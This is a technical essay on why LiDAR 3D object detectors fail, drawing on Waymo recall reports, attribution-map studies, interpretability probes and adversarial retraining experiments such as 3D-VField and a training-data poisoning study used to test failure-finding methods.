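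Waymo gave a similar explanation after two of its cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's path. Unlike a normal vehicle, the pickup wasn't moving in roughly the direction it faced. The error could have started with a wrong heading from the detector, but Waymo doesn't report a heading error.

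In late 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the buses' lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a new method of predicting others' intentions. The software treated the cars as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved them out of its way. It had recognised the bus, so this failure is not evidence of a fault in the detector.

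The flood recall of May 2026 also concerns a car's response to a hazard it had detected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that an empty car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway.

In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley, partly because of its perception system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a collision. The pole had to be in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The map also had to lack a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, and the perception system had to give the pole a "low damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.

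The system must have registered the pole as an object, because it assigned the pole a low damage score. The fault could lie in the features, if they failed to distinguish a solid pole from something soft such as a tall weed, or in the stage that turned those features into a score. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, so the repair doesn't show where the fault lay.

Collisions with gates and chains are more plausible examples of failed detection, but less public information is available about them. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after seven collisions, and Waymo reported nine more by the end of the year, according to InsideEVs. NHTSA examined how well the cars avoided stationary and semi-stationary objects, regardless of whether a collision resulted from a missed object or a wrong response. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles that had already received new software.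 It entered "not reported" as the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*.

InsideEVs writes that the cars had trouble "identifying certain obstacles", which goes further than the published findings. Few laser beams may hit something as thin as a chain, which could make it hard to detect in Jiang and colleagues' sense. Chains could also be rare in the training data, or the system could have detected the chain and judged it harmless, as it may have done with the pole.

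The latest of these recalls comes closest to an admission that the system failed to recognise something. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. A month later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo writes that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs. It attributes the Bay Area cases to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

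A construction zone consists of many objects, not one with a box around it, so a car could detect every cone correctly and still fail to conclude that the cones close a lane. Waymo's new software is better at recognizing construction zones, changes the car's priorities and lowers its speed when the car detects that it may be in one.

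## Which points and features the detector relies on

Recall reports rarely identify the sensor data behind a failure. For a research detector, an attribution map can estimate how much each point in a scan contributed to a particular box. If detectors miss low cars because of the cars' roofs, for example, points on the roof should have high values in the map.

### Removing points at random

*OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make such maps using only a detector's inputs and outputs. The method, OccAM, runs the detector on the full scan and stores the boxes. It then divides the space into 20-centimetre cubes, deletes the points in a random selection of cubes, and runs the detector again. It does this 3,000 times, turning and shifting the cubes each time so that the same points don't always disappear together.

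After each run, OccAM finds the new box most similar to the original one. If the two boxes don't overlap or have different classes, their similarity, S, is zero. Otherwise, S is the new box's detection score multiplied by three numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how well the position, size and heading match. For example, a box with a detection score of 0.8, a position match of 0.8, a size match of 0.9 and a heading match of 1 has a similarity of 0.58.

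The value of point j is the average similarity over the runs that included it:

$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,\omega_{ij}}{\sum_i \omega_{ij}}$$

where ω_ij is 1 if run i kept the point and 0 if it did not.

OccAM keeps only 15% of the cubes at 25 metres, and fewer nearer the sensor, because if the detector found the car in every run, the map would not show which points matter. Suppose a detector finds a car perfectly when either the roof or the number plate is kept and misses it otherwise, and each part fits in one cube. The roof and the plate then both get a value of 1. A point on the road gets 1 − 0.85² = 0.28, because the roof or the plate is present in 28% of the runs that include that point. If OccAM kept 90% of the cubes, the road point would get 0.99, and the map would be almost uniform.

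A high value therefore means that a part helps the detector when most of the scan is missing, but the detector may still find the car without that part. In this example, it would find a car with no roof because the scan would still include the plate.

### Roofs, number plates and empty boxes

Schinagl and colleagues averaged attribution maps over many KITTI cars for PointPillars, SECOND and PV-RCNN. The roof was important for all three detectors, but the doors mattered little. Number plates, which reflect laser light strongly, were important for PointPillars, less so for PV-RCNN and least for SECOND. A version of PointPillars trained without echo strength relied more on the car's edges.

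This fits the *OBJVanish* experiment in which changing only the echo strength made six detectors miss more pedestrians. Bright number plates can't explain the SHIFT3D results, though, because Chen and colleagues trained their detectors without echo strength.

The A-pillars, the posts on either side of the windscreen, mattered little to PointPillars, more to SECOND and most to PV-RCNN. Schinagl and colleagues attribute this to how finely each detector processes the points, with PointPillars the coarsest and PV-RCNN the finest. The difference may therefore come from the detectors' designs rather than from what they learned about cars.

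PointPillars sometimes reported a car when the predicted box contained no points. The maps showed that these detections relied on gaps in the ground points that resembled a car's shadow. PointPillars therefore makes some use of shadows, though evidently not enough to find every car with Tu and colleagues' object on its roof.

### Integrated gradients

Another way to make a map is to use the detector's gradients. A gradient can be close to zero for an important input if the score is already near its maximum. The method of integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline input b and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input x. If F is the score, input i receives

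$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and the values for all inputs add up to F(x) − F(b).

The attribution values depend on the baseline. For F = x₁x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a value of 1, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first input 0.5 and the second 1.5. Both pairs add up to 2, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one baseline over the other.

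*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) applied the method to PointPillars and SECOND. In its baseline, all of the car's points are at a single location, usually the nearest corner of an area around the car. They then move horizontally to their real positions in 25 steps. Halfway through, the car has its normal height but only half its normal length and width, so the map partly reflects how the detector responds to squashed cars.

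You et al. added up the maps for many cars between 5 and 8 metres from the sensor, in KITTI and nuScenes, to produce one top-down map for the whole class. PointPillars relied most on the left corner, and SECOND on an L-shaped edge.

They checked the maps by deleting or shifting the points in one-degree slices of recorded scans. When they started with the slices the map ranked highest, PointPillars' recall on KITTI fell to zero after 30 slices. When they chose slices at random, recall reached zero only after they had altered all 50 slices in the area. They conclude that detectors rely on evidence concentrated in a small part of the object.

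The numbers don't support this very well. The area is 1.5 times as long and as wide as the car, so the car takes up roughly 33 of the 50 slices, and thirty well-chosen slices can contain nearly all of it. Smaller changes are more informative, and altering the ten highest-ranked slices, almost a third of the car's width as the sensor sees it, hid only 26.5% of the cars.

### A map of the detector or of the points?

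The maps may also show where the points are, not just how the detector uses them. You et al. sum the values of all the points in each cell, so a cell with many points can get a large total. The points on a car's two visible sides form an L when seen from above, regardless of how the detector uses them.

Traffic rules could explain why the left corner is important. In Germany, oncoming cars have their left side towards the sensor, and so do cars parked on the right that face the same way as the sensor's vehicle. nuScenes would be a good test because it was recorded in Boston, where people drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. If traffic rules are the cause, the important corner should change sides between the two cities.

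Another result suggests that the maps aren't specific to each detector. You and colleagues hid 88.1% of cars from SECOND using 30 slices chosen from its own map, and 94.8% using slices chosen from PointPillars' map. They take this as evidence that the detectors share weaknesses, but the maps would also be interchangeable if they only showed where the points are. Disturbing slices with negative values also hid cars, though less efficiently. If the signs were reliable, removing those points should have made the cars easier to detect.

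Moving the baseline from the corner to the sensor's position made little difference. With 20 slices, the share of hidden cars was 90.7%, compared with 87.7% for the corner baseline. However, this test can't distinguish between maps that remove the car's points about equally fast. The results also cover only two older detectors. The tested cars were close to the sensor and returned far more points than most cars on the road, so the same corner or edge may not matter at 40 metres.

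### Three maps of the same detector

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FFAM*, used SECOND's internal features to make their maps. The features form a table F, with one row for each occupied voxel. FFAM approximates it by the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

$$F \approx HW$$

Each of the 64 rows of W is a recurring pattern of features, which Liu and colleagues call a concept. H records how strongly each voxel shows each concept. FFAM adds up each voxel's values in H and multiplies the total by the size of the gradient for the chosen box.

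The results below are all for detectors trained on KITTI.

| Method | What gives a point a high value | PointPillars | SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| OccAM | It helps when most of the scan is missing | Roof, number plates | Roof, A-pillars |
| FFAM | Its voxel has strong features and a large gradient | – | Four corners |
| You and colleagues | The score responds to it as the car grows from the baseline | Left corner | L-shaped edge |

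The corners and the L-shaped edge overlap, but the roof is hard to reconcile with either. Seen from above, it lies in the middle of the car, where You and colleagues found low or negative values. In FFAM's results, the top of the car mattered mainly for the height of the box, while the detection score depended on the corners. Each method therefore gives a different account of what SECOND uses to recognise a car.

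Liu and colleagues report that FFAM does much better than OccAM in a deletion test, which removes points in order of importance and records how fast the box's IoU falls. The area under the resulting curve was 0.071 for FFAM and 0.286 for OccAM (lower is better).

However, the test also includes the ground and other objects near the car, so a map can do well by ranking every point on the car above every point on the ground. OccAM is at a disadvantage because it gives irrelevant points positive values, like the road point in the example above. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the highest value in OccAM's map was on the object 95% of the time, but only about 2% of the map's total value was there. FFAM may have won by separating the car from the background, which wouldn't show that corners matter more than roofs. It would be fairer to compare the two methods by removing only points inside the detected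 boxes, as Schinagl and colleagues did in their own test.

The concepts contributed little to FFAM's result. Gradients alone scored 0.082, and using 8 concepts instead of 64 made almost no difference. The good score is therefore not evidence that SECOND stores 64 recognisable parts of cars. In *InfoCons*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want explanations of point-cloud networks to be faithful to the network and to consist of parts that people recognise. These aims can conflict, because a method that favours nameable parts will hide a detector's reliance on scattered points that form no such part.

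It is also hard to tell mistakes from correct detections by their maps. Liu and colleagues found that the average map for false detections looked much like the one for correct detections, and infer that the detector had found a similar pattern in both. But they counted a box as false if its IoU with a real car was below 0.7, so some of these detections were probably real cars with badly fitting boxes. Individual cases are clearer. In an example from Schinagl and colleagues, PointPillars took a dumpster for a car, and the map has high values along the dumpster's top rear edge, where a car might have a roof rail.

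### Do the maps agree with the failures?

The studies agree most about the roof. Tu and colleagues hid cars from a detector by adding points above the roof, and OccAM found that points on the roof matter a great deal to detection. One method adds points and the other removes them, so they are unlikely to share a flaw.

The maps provide less evidence about SHIFT3D's claim that a low chassis fools detectors. A high value on the roof means that the detector uses those points, but it doesn't show that the detector's score falls when they are lower. The detector might need a flat surface on top of the car and accept it at any normal height. Liu and colleagues found that SECOND uses the highest points to set the height of its box, but hardly any other points indicate how tall a car is.

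The evidence that detectors memorise templates is mixed. Reliance on a car's four corners might reflect a stored outline, but Liu and colleagues point out that the laser often reaches the corners when other parts are missing from the scan, so corners would be useful without any template. Detectors trained on Waymo relied instead on the front, back and A-pillars. This difference could be an effect of the training data, but the Waymo detectors also had different designs.

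Averaging over many cars can hide such variation. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and Yuan, 2026) sorted about 400,000 objects by whether a camera, a LiDAR or both had detected them. Objects that only the camera detected were most common between 10 and 30 metres, and objects behind the vehicle depended more on LiDAR. Averaging the attributions over all distances hid some of these patterns. The average map of a car could likewise combine near cars that a detector recognises by their pillars with distant cars that it recognises by little more than a roof edge.

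### What carries over from classifiers

In their tests on rotated objects, Shen and colleagues measured each region's contribution by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the average change in the score when the region joins a random set of the others. If φ_i is the value of region i and T is a transformation, such as a rotation, the region's sensitivity is

$$a_i = \frac{\max_T \phi_i(T) - \min_T \phi_i(T)}{Z}$$

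where Z is the average total size of all the regions' values. The table shows the averages for objects in ModelNet10, a collection of household items.

| Network | Rotation | Translation | Scale | Edge-like structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.159 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| PointNet++ | 0.171 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.018 |
| PointConv | 0.145 | 0.0002 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| GCNN | 0.174 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
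| GCNN trained against rotation and translation | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the sizes of the changes differ. Shen and colleagues rotated objects by up to 45 degrees and moved them by up to 0.5 units, but to change the local structure they moved each point by at most 0.03. Rotation would probably have the largest effect for that reason alone. Comparing networks within a column is safer. PointConv is almost unaffected by translation because it uses only the relative positions of points, while PointNet uses their absolute coordinates.

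This lesson about coordinates also applies to detectors such as PointRCNN, which uses relative positions too. The rotation result applies less well, because cars hardly ever tilt by 45 degrees and detectors are trained on cars with many different headings. Rotation sensitivity also depends heavily on training. GCNN's fell from 0.174 to 0.034 after training against rotation and translation.

Shen and colleagues also found that the regions most sensitive to rotation, usually edges and corners, tended to contribute most to the score. The correlation between sensitivity and contribution was between 0.60 and 0.83 for the five ordinary networks. The corners FFAM highlights fit this pattern, but Shen's classifiers, unlike a LiDAR detector, received points from all sides of an object.

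The method Shen and colleagues used to remove a region would cause problems in a driving scene. Some of the networks need a minimum number of points, so they moved the unwanted points to the centre of the object instead of deleting them. A network can respond to the resulting clump. When tested on another dataset, the specially trained GCNN confidently classified an "empty" object, whose points were all at the centre, as a knife. Schinagl and colleagues also note that points inside a real car can be informative, for instance when the laser reaches the driver through a side window.

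Shen and colleagues conclude from a further test that most of these networks rely on small, local structures rather than the shape of the whole object. The test measures how much two regions contribute together beyond their separate contributions, with few or many other regions present. But it averages over all pairs of regions before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative effects cancel out, and a network that relies heavily on large structures could still score close to zero.

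### Features that collapse onto simple geometry

In *Sonata*, Wu, DeTone and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained without labels to give each point in a point cloud similar features in two altered copies of the scene. They picked a point on the arm of a sofa and checked which other points had similar features. In one earlier network, these were points on surfaces facing the same way. In another, they were points at the same height. Wu and colleagues call this the "geometric shortcut".

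The Sonata paper measured how much this shortcut weakens the learned features by using a linear probe, a single layer trained to classify each point from the frozen features. On ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scenes, the best earlier method scored 21.8%, compared with 77.6% for a network trained on labels from the start. The paper attributes the shortcut to the way point-cloud networks use coordinates to decide which points to combine, which gives them access to height and surface direction even when training hides the other inputs. Sonata makes the shortcut harder to use, for example by training on coarser features and disturbing the coordinates of hidden points, and it scored 72.5% on the same test.

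Detectors usually learn from labelled boxes. If a detector gave a hedge and a car the same features because they had the same height, training would penalise it for the resulting errors. Its features are therefore unlikely to collapse to height alone, but it could still rely on height where that usually gives the right answer. Sonata shows how easily a point-cloud network can pick up height, which makes SHIFT3D's low-chassis claim more plausible but does not test it. Wu and colleagues trained and tested Sonata on driving scans, where its linear probe scored 66.1% on nuScenes against 80.4% for a network trained on labels, but the task was to label points rather than draw boxes.

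### Reading a detector's features directly

Attribution maps aren't enough to determine what a detector represents. The two invented detectors that gave every car the same score would also have identical OccAM maps, although only one computed length. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) similarly argue that attribution maps for driving models show what a model focuses on but not what it has learned to represent.

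Few studies examine the features of 3D detectors directly. One of the closest is *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (Kim, Samplawski and Marlin, 2026), which examines networks trained only to draw 2D boxes on photographs. These networks produce a list of numbers for each object, usually 256. Kim and colleagues froze the networks and trained small probes to predict each object's distance and 3D position from its list. The non-linear probes estimated distance at least as well as Depth Anything 2, a dedicated depth network that had no extra training for the task. Their error in 3D position was only a fraction of a metre larger than that of MonoDETR, a detector trained with 3D boxes.

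These networks may not represent distance directly. The list has to contain the object's class and its box in the image, because the network computes both from it. A probe could use the size formula to calculate distance from the box and a typical height for the class. Training another probe on only the class and box would show how much the rest of the list adds.

*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) traces the contributions of cameras, LiDAR and radar through the layers of a network that combines them. This can show which sensor a prediction relied on, but not which property of the object.

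A sparse autoencoder could help with that. It approximates a layer's output x as a combination of a few directions from a long list D:

$$x \approx Dz$$

where most of the entries in z are zero. The autoencoder may be able to separate features that a layer stores in superposition. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) calls itself the first application of sparse autoencoders to 3D representations, so the technique is new to this field.

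Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on models that plan a path directly from sensor data. Suppressing individual directions associated with mistakes made the models better at avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, so those directions had influenced the models' decisions. These models score possible paths instead of drawing boxes around objects. In a LiDAR detector, a researcher could look for a direction that responds to roof height and check whether changing it alters the scores of low cars.

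## Retraining as a test of the explanation

Another way to test an explanation is to change the detector's training data. If a detector misses low cars because it trained on too few of them, training it on more of them should help it find real low cars, not only the virtual ones that a search produced. The added data should also help more with low cars than with ordinary cars.

Suppose one detector trains on extra examples with a property P, and a control detector trains on equally many extra examples without it. If R is recall, the gain specific to P is

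$$\big[R_{\text{target}}(P) - R_{\text{control}}(P)\big] - \big[R_{\text{target}}(\text{not } P) - R_{\text{control}}(\text{not } P)\big]$$

The control accounts for the benefit of training longer or on more data, and the second bracket subtracts any improvement that also helps ordinary cars. SHIFT3D reported a small gain from fine-tuning but did not include such a control or test on real cars shaped like its altered ones. Jiang and colleagues came closer by comparing the effect of adding rare real vehicles with that of adding randomly chosen ones.

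### Training on deformed cars

*3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2022) deforms the real cars in KITTI scans. The method fills a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, 20 centimetres apart. It scales the box to fit each car and moves each LiDAR point according to the two nearest arrows. A search adjusts the arrows to lower PointPillars' scores on all the training cars at once, using the same loss as SHIFT3D.

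Points can move only along their laser beams, and each arrow can be at most 30 centimetres long. Combining neighbouring arrows keeps the surface fairly smooth. Because the visible side of a car depends on the viewing angle, the researchers learn separate grids for 12 angles, with six versions of each. They then train a new detector, deforming one randomly chosen car in each scene.

CrashD, a dataset of simulated scans, was built to test the result on unusual shapes. Its cars were crashed in a driving simulator, scanned in an empty car park, then repaired and scanned again in the same places. The damaged and repaired sets together contain 46,936 cars, from 12 normal models and 7 rare, mostly old ones.

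The table gives AP before and after adding deformed cars to the training data. All the detectors were trained only on KITTI. Part-A² extends PointRCNN by also predicting where each point lies within its object. A match requires an IoU of at least 0.7, or 0.5 on Waymo.

| Detector | KITTI | Waymo | Normal, repaired | Normal, damaged | Rare, repaired | Rare, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.1 → 77.1 | 40.9 → 44.6 | 65.2 → 68.0 | 43.7 → 52.9 | 34.1 → 43.4 | 22.5 → 30.4 |
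| SECOND | 78.7 → 78.6 | 42.5 → 43.5 | 72.7 → 76.5 | 56.7 → 60.5 | 41.9 → 47.5 | 32.8 → 36.1 |
| Part-A² | 79.2 → 79.3 | 49.8 → 56.1 | 83.1 → 88.8 | 63.3 → 73.8 | 74.0 → 81.1 | 52.3 → 61.3 |

Every detector improved on the unfamiliar cars, and accuracy on KITTI hardly changed. The arrows also helped SECOND and Part-A², although the search for them had used only PointPillars.

Results on the repaired cars help show whether the training helped with damage in particular. PointPillars gained 9.2 points on damaged normal cars and 2.8 on the same cars after repair, so over 6 points of its gain seem specific to damage. SECOND gained equally on both. On the rare car models, both detectors improved more on the repaired cars than on the damaged ones. Training on deformed cars therefore seems to have helped more with unfamiliar shapes in general than with damage.

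CrashD is simulated, and the Waymo test uses real scans but doesn't separate damaged or oddly shaped cars from the rest, so neither test measures whether the training helps with real damaged cars.

### What the retrained detector did better

Most of PointPillars' misses in CrashD were cars it had found but boxed badly. Of the 11,811 damaged rare cars, it missed 7,123 at an IoU threshold of 0.7 but only 245 at 0.5. Training on deformed cars reduced these numbers to 5,800 and 131, mainly by making the boxes fit better. Poor fit was not the problem with SHIFT3D's reshaped cars.

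The retrained detector also produced fewer false alarms. In scenes with repaired normal cars, the number of boxes that matched no car, even at an IoU of 0.1, fell from 4,069 to 419. This drop helps raise AP but has little to do with recognising damaged cars.

In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) examined how the learned arrows deform cars. From most angles, the arrows pulled one corner of the car towards the sensor and pushed the opposite corner away. This makes the car look slightly turned, so the detector draws a turned box that overlaps the true one less. The researchers suggest that training on such cars improves the detector's estimates of heading. If so, the arrows exposed a weakness in judging heading, which an engineer who saw only the better results on crashed cars could easily mistake for a weakness with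 dents.

Car size mattered more than these deformations. The size correction described earlier raised AP for damaged rare cars from 22.5 to 48.2, and adding deformed cars raised it further to 76.4. The combined gain of 54 points is much larger than the sum of the separate gains, about 34. A likely reason is that a box needs both the right size and the right heading to reach an IoU of 0.7, so correcting only one often isn't enough.

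### Would other changes have helped as much?

More varied training data can help a detector even if the diagnosis that inspired it is wrong. Several comparisons in the two studies by Lehner and colleagues test this. All the results below are for PointPillars trained on KITTI.

| Change to the training cars | Waymo | Normal, repaired | Rare, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.9 | 65.2 | 22.5 |
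| Arrows without any learning | 41.6 | 62.9 | 21.8 |
| Arrows learned for another task | 40.7 | 59.2 | 28.2 |
| Learned arrows, without the beam and smoothness rules | 41.0 | 60.4 | 27.6 |
| Influential points removed (10% of each altered car) | 40.3 | 66.5 | 28.1 |
| Full 3D-VField method | 44.6 | 68.0 | 30.4 |

On Waymo, only the full method helped much, which is the best evidence that the choice of deformation matters. On damaged rare cars, however, removing points without moving any achieved about 70% of the full method's gain. Arrows learned for another task, labelling every point in a scan, did about as well. Most of the improvement on these cars therefore doesn't depend on the particular deformations that fool PointPillars.

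The unlearned arrows seem to be the random control that the test needs, but they may have been too short. The search starts from random arrows of at most 1 centimetre in each direction and can lengthen them to 30 centimetres. If the control used the starting arrows unchanged, it shows only that tiny random shifts don't help. A fair control would use random arrows that move the points as far as the learned ones do.

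The point-labelling experiments show more clearly that training can work without the right diagnosis. Arrows learned against PointPillars lowered the IoU for car points (the overlap between the predicted and true sets of points) of Cylinder3D, a network that labels points, only from 96.2 to 94.5. Yet training Cylinder3D on cars deformed by those arrows raised its IoU for cars on Waymo from 63.7 to 70.8. Training with arrows learned against Cylinder3D itself, which fooled it more often, did no better, raising the IoU to 70.7.

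Other work on training data needs similar controls. *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026) attributes good results on new datasets mainly to moving and dropping points during training. But the experiment behind this claim kept those two changes fixed and varied only others, such as scaling and flipping. It shows that stronger versions of the other changes didn't help, but it doesn't measure the effect of moving and dropping points.

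### A rival explanation

Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, blame poor results on new datasets on something else: detectors rely too heavily on the absolute coordinates of points. They replaced the coordinates with a description of the shape formed by the points in each voxel. If the N points p_i have the mean μ, the main part of this description is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - \mu)(p_i - \mu)^{\top}$$

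which records how far the points spread in each direction. Moving all the points by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

With this input and no deformed cars, PointPillars trained on KITTI scored 48.9 on Waymo, compared with 44.6 for 3D-VField. SECOND scored 56.5, compared with 43.5 for 3D-VField. Changing the input helped more than deforming the cars, but an engineer who had tested only deformed cars might have concluded that unfamiliar shapes were the main problem.

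Malić and colleagues also tested their diagnosis more directly by training three versions of Voxel R-CNN, a two-stage voxel detector, on nuScenes and evaluating them on KITTI. The mAP was 21.1 with coordinates alone, 22.5 with coordinates and Σ, and 37.6 with Σ alone. Adding information about local shape hardly helped, but then removing the coordinates raised mAP by 15.1 points. On nuScenes itself, the three versions scored within 1.4 points of each other, so testing only on the training dataset would not have revealed the problem.

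The benefit of training on deformed cars also depends on the datasets and the detector. When Malić and colleagues trained Voxel R-CNN on Waymo and tested it on KITTI, 3D-VField raised car AP only from 19.3 to 19.4. Waymo's cars may already be varied enough, or the deformations may not suit this detector.

### When retraining fails

Failed retraining doesn't refute the explanation either, because the training may have been unsuitable. The learning rate may have been too low, as it perhaps was in SHIFT3D's study. Too few or too many examples could also hide a real effect. When Lehner and colleagues deformed half the cars in each scene instead of one, AP on Waymo was 39.6, below standard training. When they deformed all of them, it fell to 32.8, and AP on KITTI fell from 77.1 to 59.3, because the detector never saw a normal car.

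The number of viewing angles mattered too. AP on Waymo was 40.4 with one set of arrows for all angles and 40.3 with 360 sets. A researcher who tried only these two settings would have concluded that deformed cars don't help on Waymo.

If a retrained detector still can't handle new examples of the same synthetic kind, the training failed and the explanation remains untested. Retraining worked in 3D-VField, where the learned deformations hid 63.4% of validation cars from the standard PointPillars but only 21.8% from the retrained one. SHIFT3D's fine-tuned detector largely failed on new examples, so that study provides little evidence about whether examples missing from the training data caused the failures.

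If a detector passes this check but still misses real cars with the property, the explanation may be wrong, or the synthetic cars may be poor copies of the real ones. Adding real examples to the training data would help tell these possibilities apart.

### Planting a false association

The opposite approach is to give a detector a known fault through its training data and then check whether a failure-finding method can identify it. Because the fault is known, the method's explanation could be compared with a correct answer, which is not available for ordinary detectors.

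Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, altered a small share of a detector's training scans, keeping all the labels correct, so that it would associate a particular cluster of points with cars. In simulated tests with a low score threshold of 0.1, PointPillars then failed to detect 99% of the pedestrians and cyclists with the cluster added, and in 73% of cases it reported a car nearby instead.

As a control, Parsons and Li trained another detector in the same way with a cluster of randomly placed points. It missed all the pedestrians and cyclists that had this cluster, and reported a car in 42% of cases. The exact arrangement of the points therefore had little effect on whether the detector missed the person, but a large effect on whether it reported a car. On SECOND, the random cluster produced more false cars than the original one at the low threshold (56.5% against 47.5%), but far fewer at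 a threshold of 0.5 (8.0% against 25.5%).

*MIRAGE* doesn't report how a detector trained without the altered scans responds to the cluster. Parsons and Li designed the cluster to look like a car to a different detector, so it might fool an ordinary one too. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 73% comes from the planted association.

Parsons and Li also didn't test whether any method could recover the association from the trained detector. They mention a family of methods for reconstructing a planted pattern but didn't pursue it because they consider it poorly suited to detectors, which produce many boxes for each scan. *MIRAGE* therefore provides no evidence that failure-finding methods can reveal what a detector has wrongly learned.

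SHIFT3D would be a poor tool for finding this fault because it searches for cars with low scores, whereas the planted cluster makes other objects look like cars to the detector. SHIFT3D's generator also produces only closed, carlike shapes. OccAM might do better, but someone would first have to find a scan in which the detector labels a pedestrian with the cluster as a car. OccAM's map for that scan should assign high values to the cluster's points.

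A fairer test of SHIFT3D would plant a fault that it can express. A researcher could replace every low car in one detector's training data with a taller one and train a second detector on the original data. The researcher would then run the same search on both detectors and ask people to describe the resulting shapes, without telling them which detector each shape came from. If people described the shapes as low equally often for both detectors, the low shapes would probably come from the search or the shape generator. If people described the first detector's shapes as low much more often, SHIFT3D would have recovered the gap that the researcher created.
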